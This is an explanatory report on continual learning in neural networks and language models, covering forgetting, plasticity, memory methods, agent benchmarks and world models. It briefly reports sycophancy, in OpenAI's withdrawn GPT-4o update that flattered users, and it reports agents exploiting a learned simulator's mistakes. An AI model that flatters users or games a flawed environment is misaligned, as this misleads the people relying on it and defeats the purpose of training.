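Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a standard test where each task uses the same images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally kept it from learning the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and remembered the first. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of one point for human-level play. Without EWC,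 the agent's total stayed below one point, while agents with EWC learned several games. But those agents also had a replay memory for each game and some game-specific parameters, so the result was not due to the penalty alone.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight. It estimates each weight's importance separately, and the estimate is accurate only near the old solution. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication, found that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks. *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (2020) trained small networks on five shuffled-digit tasks in a row and reported a less favourable result for EWC.

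| Training method | Accuracy on the first task after all five | Accuracy on the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.6% | 92.4% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| A-GEM, which blocks changes that would harm stored old examples | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Plain with dropout, which switches off random units during training | 88.2% | 89.9% |

EWC's advantage over plain training is no larger than the variation between runs, so how much it helps seems to depend heavily on the setup. A-GEM's strong result suggests that keeping even a small store of real examples helps more than roughly estimating which weights matter. Dropout illustrates the trade-off between stability and plasticity, since it preserved the first task best but learned the last one worst.

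A third family of methods gives each task its own parameters, by adding new units to the network or by reserving part of it. This protects old skills, but the network grows or runs out of unused parameters, and it has to identify which task it is facing. Strict separation also prevents it from applying earlier learning to new tasks. With a new pair of weights for combined orders, the café network would set both to 2.5. It would get the £5 total right but would price a cake alone at £2.50, because it could not use the £2 coffee price it had already learned. Some designs reduce this problem by feeding the output of the old parameters into the new ones.

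### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks even when it doesn't have to remember old ones. Dohare and colleagues, a group at the University of Alberta that includes Sutton, showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, tested it on new photographs of the same classes, and then moved on to another pair. A thousand classes give about half a million possible pairs. The pairs do not get harder over time, and the team never tested the network on earlier ones, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

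*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the team's earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which means the error rate roughly doubled. A linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple patterns, scores about the same, so the deeper network had lost nearly all the benefit of its extra layers. The team found similar declines across many network designs and training settings.

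In related experiments, many units had become dormant, meaning that they output zero on almost every input. Training corrects a unit according to its effect on the error, so a unit that always outputs zero gets no correction and cannot recover. Other units had become near copies of each other. A new network's random weights make its units behave in different ways, which later training can build on. Long training reduces this variety, and standard methods do not restore it.

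Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding randomness. Backpropagation is the usual method of working out how each weight should change. The new version also keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, u, and updates it at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and each w is a weight that carries this output to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. At intervals, the algorithm resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit does not affect the rest of the network at first. Zero outgoing weights also give the unit a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset for a fixed number of steps. Resets are rare. In one experiment, the algorithm reset one of the last layer's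 512 units about every 200 steps.

With this change, the network kept learning new ImageNet pairs, apparently indefinitely. In another test, the team added classes five at a time until there were 100. A conventionally trained network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. The most severe failure occurred when a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO, an algorithm developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Under constant conditions, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Continual backpropagation, together with a slight pull on all weights towards zero, kept it improving for 50 million steps.

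Simpler remedies also help. Pulling weights towards zero was enough by itself to keep the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, though it left the robot's weights too small for it to settle on a good way of walking. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes pulling weights towards their random starting values, which worked about as well as continual backpropagation on new test images. EWC instead pulls weights towards the values they had after training. Dropout, which helped networks remember old digits so well, made loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' tests, so a method that helps with one of the two problems can aggravate the other.

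### What happens in large language models?

These experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. Large networks should, in theory, forget less. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a network with more weights than it needs has many equally good solutions to a task, so a solution to the next task probably lies near the current one.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), brings together mixed evidence. The most encouraging results come from continued pretraining. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text mixed with a small amount of the old, and raised the size of the training steps again at the start. The models learned the new text and became hardly any worse at predicting the old.

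Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on a narrower set of examples, causes more trouble. Yun Luo and colleagues found that models lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they were fine-tuned on one task after another. Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more, perhaps because they started out more capable. Models trained on the sequence of new tasks in the TRACE benchmark also became less safe and worse at following instructions. Companies that release a model in successive versions have to manage these losses.

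Some of the damage is easier to repair than it looks. Junhao Zheng and colleagues found that a model can seem to have forgotten an old task when it has only stopped applying its knowledge to it. Freezing the network's lower layers largely prevented this "spurious forgetting". Forgetting also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning often makes a model imitate text it would be unlikely to write, which can require large changes to the model. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so it stays closer to its earlier behaviour and forgets less. The heavy use of RL since 2024 may therefore have made forgetting easier to control.

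In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of order more cleanly. They generated 23.4 billion tokens of text in five stages, based on what children learn up to age ten, and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the stages in sequence. They then compared it with a model trained on the same stages mixed together, which shows how much the first model forgot because of the order alone.

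Researchers have tested plasticity only in small language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters on several languages and checked how well they could still learn from Vietnamese text. Models of every size eventually got worse at this, even when the mix of languages stayed constant. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

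This could matter for the biggest models, because developers also train larger models on more text. If the delay grew with the square root of model size, a model 100 times larger could train for ten times as long before its plasticity declined. But the Chinchilla rule would give it 100 times as much text, so larger models would come closer to the problem. This extrapolates far beyond 314 million parameters, and there is some evidence against it. If Nesov is right that OpenAI and Anthropic have lowered their losses by training existing networks for longer, those networks could still learn after a full round of pretraining.

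### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Sutton thinks such repairs miss the point because all learning is continual and a separate training phase is unusual. In July 2026, he and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. The lab is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. They made their case on Sequoia Capital's podcast that August.

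The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore store only an approximation of the world, and has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that making the agent larger does not remove this need. In its formal setting, the agent is part of its environment, so its capacity is limited relative to that environment however large the agent becomes.

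The hypothesis is a convincing argument that a useful agent must take in new information after release, but a weaker argument that its weights must change, since a model with fixed weights can save what it learns in files and read them later. It also doesn't settle how often the agent should be updated. Retraining every few months might be enough to keep up with changes in a programming language, but not in a colleague's preferences.

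Sutton also called the industry's use of synthetic data "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...*, he argued that nobody can synthesise data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself. Someone must also decide which data to generate, so the process again depends on human judgement, which he thinks it should do without.

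Sutton's objection is too broad as a general verdict. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage disappears if the synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. The objection is weak where a program can check the examples, but much stronger for predicting how a particular customer will react, where the only reliable check is the customer's actual reaction.

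The boldest claim is that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments on that algorithm do not show this, because they tested plasticity and not memory. The ImageNet test never returned to an old pair of classes, and in the test with 100 classes the team kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. The idea may still extend to memory, because an algorithm that can identify useful units can protect them as well as replace the others. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, published an algorithm along these lines in 2024, but tested it on small networks.

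Oak Lab's first result addresses a different problem, which is that networks learn noise along with real patterns. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes it as a new version of Sutton's algorithm IDBD, which gives each weight its own step size, meaning how far one correction moves it. The step size grows when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out, as they do for random noise. In the lab's tests, the new version learned the real pattern, while standard training also learned the noise. Weights with tiny step sizes hardly change, so the method might protect some old knowledge, much as a stiff spring does in EWC. It would not help the café network, however, because every combined order pushes the coffee weight in the same direction, which would make its step size grow.

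The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts. Sutton hopes to reach this goal in five to ten years. His design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk he gave in 2025, describes a system in which every part learns continually and every weight has a learned step size. Sutton says some parts of it would be finished if continual deep learning already worked. In July 2026 he acknowledged that nobody can build OaK yet, according to 胡's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his claim that forgetting is totally curable, unless he means curable in principle.

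Oak Lab has also ruled out replay, the remedy with the best record in large models, because its agents are meant to learn from each moment of experience without storing or replaying it. An AI company that updates its model every few months has little reason to accept that restriction, because it already has the old training text, and if one token in 20 is a repeat, replay adds only about 5% to training compute. The restriction makes more sense for a robot or a personal assistant that learns all day on a small device, because it could not keep replaying everything it had experienced.

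## Do AI agents need to change their weights to keep learning?

An agent that saves notes and leaves its weights fixed avoids catastrophic forgetting inside the network, but it is unclear whether notes are good enough for a real job. They seem to work well for rules and facts that people can put into words. Weight updates should have an advantage for skills that are hard to describe, but the experiments so far are too small to measure it.

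### Patel's argument and the replies

Patel made the case for learning on the job in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that it didn't improve. His human editors got better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his taste during a session, after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended.

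Patel compared writing better prompts to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play a difficult piece after only reading them. He also distrusted automatic summaries. After Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, condensed a long session, it often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

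In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel added the example of a biologist who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel argued that nobody would build one training pipeline for the way a particular lab prepares its slides and another for the next small task. He thinks most jobs consist of such tasks, which change from day to day.

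Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposing view in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said training gives models far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning adds a somewhat weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He said Claude Code's users rarely complain that it doesn't know their code, because it can read in one go what a new employee might take six months to learn. He thought these two kinds of learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure.

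Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work, while in many other jobs nobody has written down what an experienced employee knows. He pointed out that context windows had grown little in the previous two years and that users found models less reliable when the windows were nearly full. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem and said models may do badly on long prompts because their developers trained them on shorter ones.

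The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a position between the two in a reply to Patel's essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning (RL). In his view, models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also thought fine-tuning and a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had made this easy to do.

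The saxophone comparison understates how much a model can learn from notes, because a model that reads them already has most of the skills it needs. The comparison also involves physical movements, which are hard to describe in words. An accounting rule can be put into words, an editor's taste only partly, and recognising a macrophage depends on seeing many examples. So how much an agent can learn from notes depends heavily on the job.

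### An assistant that learns a firm's accounting rules

Suppose an AI assistant sorts a firm's invoices and reads 30,000 tokens of invoices and corrections each working day, or 600,000 in a month. The firm counts a laptop as an asset if it costs £1,000 or more, and as an expense if it costs less. In the third week, the finance director raises the threshold to £1,500.

The simplest method is to keep the whole month in the prompt. For every token, each layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the server stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. When the model processes a new token, it calculates a query q and combines the stored values like this (leaving out a scaling constant):

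output = Σ exp(q·k_j) v_j / Σ exp(q·k_j)

Here k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j. A value counts for more if its key matches the query, so the model can mostly ignore irrelevant invoices. Nothing is lost until the context window is full, though the model may overlook a detail in the middle. But the old and new limits are both in the prompt, and the model has to work out which one applies. A long cache also slows the server down. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found that the peak rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated text on one H100 chip fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

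Retrieval reduces the compute this requires by keeping the records on disk and adding only relevant passages to the prompt. However, a search for "laptop" may miss a memo about "IT equipment".

With a memory file, the agent writes the rule as a line of text and edits it when the limit changes. The file costs very little and people can read it. But it omits anything the agent didn't think worth recording, such as the reason for an exception, and the agent may apply a wrong line to every later invoice until someone corrects it.

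A cartridge is a small key-value cache that takes the place of a much longer one. The developer freezes the model and trains the keys and values directly. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge simply to predict the text of a document, it stored the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model became bad at answering questions about it. They therefore had the model quiz itself. It reads an excerpt of 512 to 4,096 tokens, asks a question about it and writes an answer. Training then finds the cartridge Z that minimises

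Σ KL(p(· | excerpt, text so far) ‖ p(· | Z, text so far))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum covers every token of the practice conversations. Suppose the model gives "asset" 90% and "expense" 10% when given the excerpt, but 50% each when given only the cartridge. The KL is then 0.37, and it falls to zero as the probabilities become equal. Training reduces this difference, so the cartridge comes to affect the model's answers in the same way as the document would.

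On long-document tests, cartridges matched the full text on average while using 38.6 times less memory and producing text 26.4 times faster at peak load. The reduction in memory ranged from about tenfold for patient records to a hundredfold for questions about research papers. One cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model's context window was 128,000 tokens. A model with that cartridge translated Kalamang better than one that read the first 130,000 tokens of the book. Two separately trained cartridges could also work together without further training.

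A cartridge loses details that the practice questions didn't cover, and people can't read it, so they can't edit it to correct the laptop limit. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) also found that a loaded cartridge disturbed answers to unrelated questions more than the full document did. The model could invent a quotation from the document or cite the document as the source of an answer about Saturn. This is probably because the document's original keys match only relevant queries, whereas the cartridge's keys were never trained to avoid matching irrelevant ones.

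Laguna and colleagues propose two fixes. The first mixes some unrelated questions into training, with the model's normal answers as the target. The second uses a router to compare each question with known examples and remove the cartridge if the question seems irrelevant. Both fixes better preserved the model's general abilities while keeping the benefit for questions about the document. Other work aims to make cartridges more practical. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends them to large document collections, while *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) avoids most of the training by keeping some original keys and calculating new values for them.

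An agent can also learn through small added weights. The usual method, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the short side of each thin matrix is 16, the two together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The added weights can store habits, such as how a firm likes its reports written, as well as facts. But they affect everything the model does while they are active. As Eyuboglu and colleagues made LoRA additions larger, the model's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. Laguna and colleagues' wider tests suggest that MMLU alone understated how much cartridges disturb the model.

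Retraining all the weights gives the model the most freedom to change, but also to forget. The model may still use the old limit in some contexts after training on the new one, as the café network kept a wrong price for coffee that its new data never tested. A developer can restore an earlier copy, but that also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

The next table compares the methods for the firm's 600,000 tokens. The memory figures are calculated from the dimensions of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, assuming its context window were long enough. The cartridge figure is based on the average 38.6-fold reduction in memory.

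| Method | Memory for one firm | Work to add the new limit | How to remove a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole month in the prompt | 79 GB | Add the memo | Delete the passage |
| Memory file of 5,000 tokens | 0.7 GB when loaded | Edit a line | Edit a line |
| Cartridge | 2 GB | About 4 chip-hours | Correct the records and retrain |
| LoRA, thickness 16 | 0.08 GB | A short training run | Retrain it or remove it |
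| Full copy of the weights | 16 GB | Up to about 8 chip-hours | Retrain from an earlier copy |

The four chip-hours come from Eyuboglu and colleagues' half-hour runs on eight H100s, and the eight chip-hours come from runs of up to an hour on 500 examples in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). A firm could rebuild its cartridge every night for a modest sum. But for a few dozen clear rules, a memory file is cheaper, quicker to change and much easier to check. The other methods are more useful when the material is too large for a file or too subtle to write down.

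### When do weight updates beat notes?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Two methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE edits a playbook of advice. Four methods change all the weights. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, while SDFT also uses the model's previous version as a teacher to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. GRPO is RL with a reward for correct answers, and SDPO learns from pairs of the model's own answers, one better and one worse. The last two methods are cartridges and In-Place TTT, which briefly adjusts some weights for each input.

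The first experiment trained the model on three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 examples of each: calling software tools, answering numerical questions about company reports, and biology. GEPA raised the score on company reports by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-Place TTT changed the scores little.

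GEPA's loss is less serious than it looks. The experiment carried a single prompt from task to task, but a company could save the prompt for the company-reports task and reload it when needed. Each task also required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to formatting errors.

A second experiment also tested facts that had changed, like the laptop limit. The facts changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and each of three training stages used 500 of them. A separate set of unchanged facts tested whether the model lost other knowledge. GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

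An appendix weakens that result considerably. Many of the Wikipedia changes only altered formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. After the team removed such changes and allowed partial credit, SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, up from 0.17 before training. The 50 changed facts in each test also appear to be separate from the 500 used for training. If so, a model could learn every fact it was trained on and still be unable to answer the test questions.

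In the third experiment, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. The model trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The prompt-based methods and GRPO got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. But near the end of the sequence, the only later year left was 2020, which had 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so the 62% is weak evidence that the model learned a lasting pattern through SDFT.

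The last experiment is the closest to office work. An agent had to complete chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model completed no chain longer than one step before fine-tuning. Afterward, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. However, it learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so the result shows that a small model can copy a better one, but not that it can learn from its own experience. The playbook and fine-tuning can't be compared directly because the two models differ in size.

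These experiments suggest that a small model that has to carry everything in one evolving prompt often loses earlier gains, and that no method of updating weights works well everywhere. The paper goes further and concludes that changing prompts is not enough in most settings, but none of the experiments tested the much longer, searchable notes that leading models can use.

### Do leading agents improve with experience?

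*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models, all with fixed weights. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first lists the fixes in newer versions, then tests a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers. It must pass each assignment before attempting the next.

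Each agent did the tasks in the same order and could carry notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next. The tasks came with almost 24,000 real files and 19 simulated applications. To pass a task, an agent had to meet every requirement on a checklist, which had 27 on average. In one run, the agent had a single attempt at each task. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

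| Model and agent software | Assignments passed, one attempt | Assignments passed, with feedback and a second attempt | Tasks completed in full, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenClaw | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
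| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hermes-Agent | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The overall percentages understate the agents' performance, because an agent that failed the first assignment also got zero for the four it never saw. In the second run, Claude Opus 5 passed 286 (76%) of the 378 assignments it reached. But it completed only 28 of the 120 tasks, which matters more to an employer who wants whole tasks finished.

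Across the 17 combinations of model and software, the median gain from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 percentage points. This doesn't measure lasting learning, since an agent might do better on a second attempt even if it remembered nothing afterwards. The exam shows how well agents complete connected work, but its developers acknowledge that to measure how much agents gain from experience, they would need to compare each agent with a copy whose memory they reset before every task.

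In the clearest result, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the second run, while OpenClaw passed 16.8% with the same six models. A company can therefore gain a lot by changing the software around a model. The exam doesn't show how much of that gain comes from better memory, because the two programs differ in more than how they manage memory, and Hermes-Agent used nearly twice as many tokens.

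### Nested Learning and SEAL

Other researchers want the model itself to learn as it works. An ordinary transformer has two speeds of change, because its context changes with every token and its weights never change after release. In Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in 2025, a model has several sets of weights that change at different speeds. A set with period C collects corrections from C inputs and then applies them together:

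θ ← θ − η Σ ∇L(x_t)

Here x_t is an input, ∇L measures how the error on that input changes with the weights θ, and η is the step size. At the accounting firm, weights with a short period could adapt to the current batch of invoices, while weights with a long period gradually learned the firm's rules. A mistaken correction would fade quickly from the fast weights, but the slow weights could learn a mistake that was repeated for weeks.

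The team's test model, Hope, also learns part of its own method of updating. The largest version had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a standard transformer of the same size. It scored less than a point higher than Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory network as it reads. Hope is a good small language model by these measures, but the results are little evidence of whether it could learn a job over several months.

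Eyuboglu and colleagues noted in 2025 that Titans and similar designs had to be trained from scratch, had not been tested at large scale, and did worse than ordinary attention on tasks that need exact recall. In-Place TTT (2026) avoids training from scratch by adding fast updates to a few layers of an existing model. In the eight-method comparison, however, it learned almost nothing from one stage to the next, which is unsurprising because it is designed to reset between inputs.

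SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT (2025), teaches an existing model to write its own training data. Given the firm's new policy, the model might write out the policy's consequences, for example that a £1,200 laptop is now an expense. SEAL fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on this text and tests the updated model on questions about the policy. It rewards the model for text that leads to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write training data that it learns well from.

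The team tested SEAL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7%. Learning to write better notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. On visual puzzles, SEAL's success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% without the RL stage, but there were only eight puzzles, chosen because the small model used could solve them with suitable training.

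Evaluating one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because each set required its own round of fine-tuning. Training also needed questions with known answers for every passage, and the model forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. SDFT, a later method from MIT, addresses this forgetting by keeping the model close to its previous behaviour. Zweiger later led the work on attention matching, which compresses context without changing the model's weights.

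### Why companies still rely on notes

As of December 2026, there is no clear public example of a leading AI company offering a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as each customer uses it. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as learning through memory files and saved skills. It treats the weights of all the models it lists as fixed, including those of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Evolving, whose name alone is not evidence that it learns from use. Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

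The nearest commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In September 2025 it described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accept. It releases new versions several times a day. All users get the same model, however, so it learns what programmers generally accept rather than adapting to each one.

Privacy is one reason to be careful about shared weights. If a model learns from one firm's invoices, another firm might be able to extract them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could recover names and phone numbers from GPT-2's training data by querying the model. Using separate cartridges or LoRA additions for each firm reduces this risk, but it also loses one of the main attractions of continual learning, that every copy could benefit from what the others learn. Deleting a customer's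 file is also much easier than removing that customer's influence from a set of weights.

Testing is harder still, because companies spend weeks checking a model before release and those checks apply only to the weights they tested. If 10,000 firms each had a model that changed every night, the developer would have 10,000 new models to check every day. Models can also learn bad behavior from users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and its standard pre-release tests had not caught the problem.

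Serving many customers is cheap mainly because they share one set of weights. A chip can load part of the network from memory once and use it to process dozens of requests together. If every firm had its own full copy, the chip would have to load different weights for each one, and a thousand firms would need 16 terabytes of storage even for an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA additions for the same firms would take up about 84 gigabytes, but running them together efficiently requires special software. Cartridges would need about 2 terabytes if each firm had a month of records, though existing servers can load them the way they load a saved prompt.

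## How does a world model work?

An AI assistant that misfiles an invoice can learn from the correction, because the mistake is easy to undo. A robot holding a glass has to know in advance what will happen if it opens its gripper. A world model supplies that kind of prediction. In the strict sense, it is a function that takes the current state of a situation and an action, and returns the next state:

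s′ = f(s, a)

For the robot, s includes the position of the glass, a is opening the gripper, and s′ is a falling glass. Most situations are partly unpredictable, so many world models return probabilities for several possible next states. A policy, rather than the world model, chooses the actions. AlphaZero had a perfect world model of chess because its programmers gave it the rules. Nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen in the same way, so a robot's world model has to learn them from data.

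### From Craik to neural networks

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an early AI version around 1990. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that his control system had a separate module, called the world model, that learned to predict its next input from past inputs and actions. Sutton's Dyna, from the same period, let an agent practise on a learned model's predictions as well as on real experience.

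David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for modern neural networks in 2018. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of their design: one network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list, and a very simple controller chose the actions. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside a simulated version of a game about dodging fireballs, and it then played the real game well. Some controllers, however, found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but these did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulation more random. Any agent that trains inside a learned model may exploit the model's mistakes.

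The term now covers much more than Craik's idea. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds world models, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use it for learned simulators, video generators and even systems that output actions. The strict definition excludes a video generator that takes no actions as input. Such a generator can show what will probably happen next, but an agent cannot use it to compare the results of two choices.

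### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent in which one module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores those results. An actor module then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

LeCun thinks language models cannot fill this role because text records too little of the world. People rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a towel folds when someone picks it up by a corner. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

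In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 20 megabytes a second. The largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, a fiftieth as much. The gap has since narrowed. If GPT-6 Astra trained on 56 to 100 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, the child has seen only three to five times as much data.

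LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about content than as a count of bytes. Video shows how objects move and respond to force in detail that no written description includes. Counting bytes is a poor way to make the point because most of what the eyes take in is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier, and children who are born blind still learn a great deal about the physical world.

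He also argues that an agent that cannot predict the effects of its actions cannot plan. It can repeat what worked in similar situations, or try something and see what happens, but it cannot compare options before acting. Few researchers would deny this. The dispute is over whether language models have already learned to make such predictions from text. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that they cannot do so reliably.

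O'Brien quotes LeCun's definition of a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

### Dreamer: practising in imagination

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn by practising inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It learned by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. A robot could not safely learn this way because it would break things while it was still learning.

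Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore set Dreamer 4 a harder problem in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It had to learn to find diamonds from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

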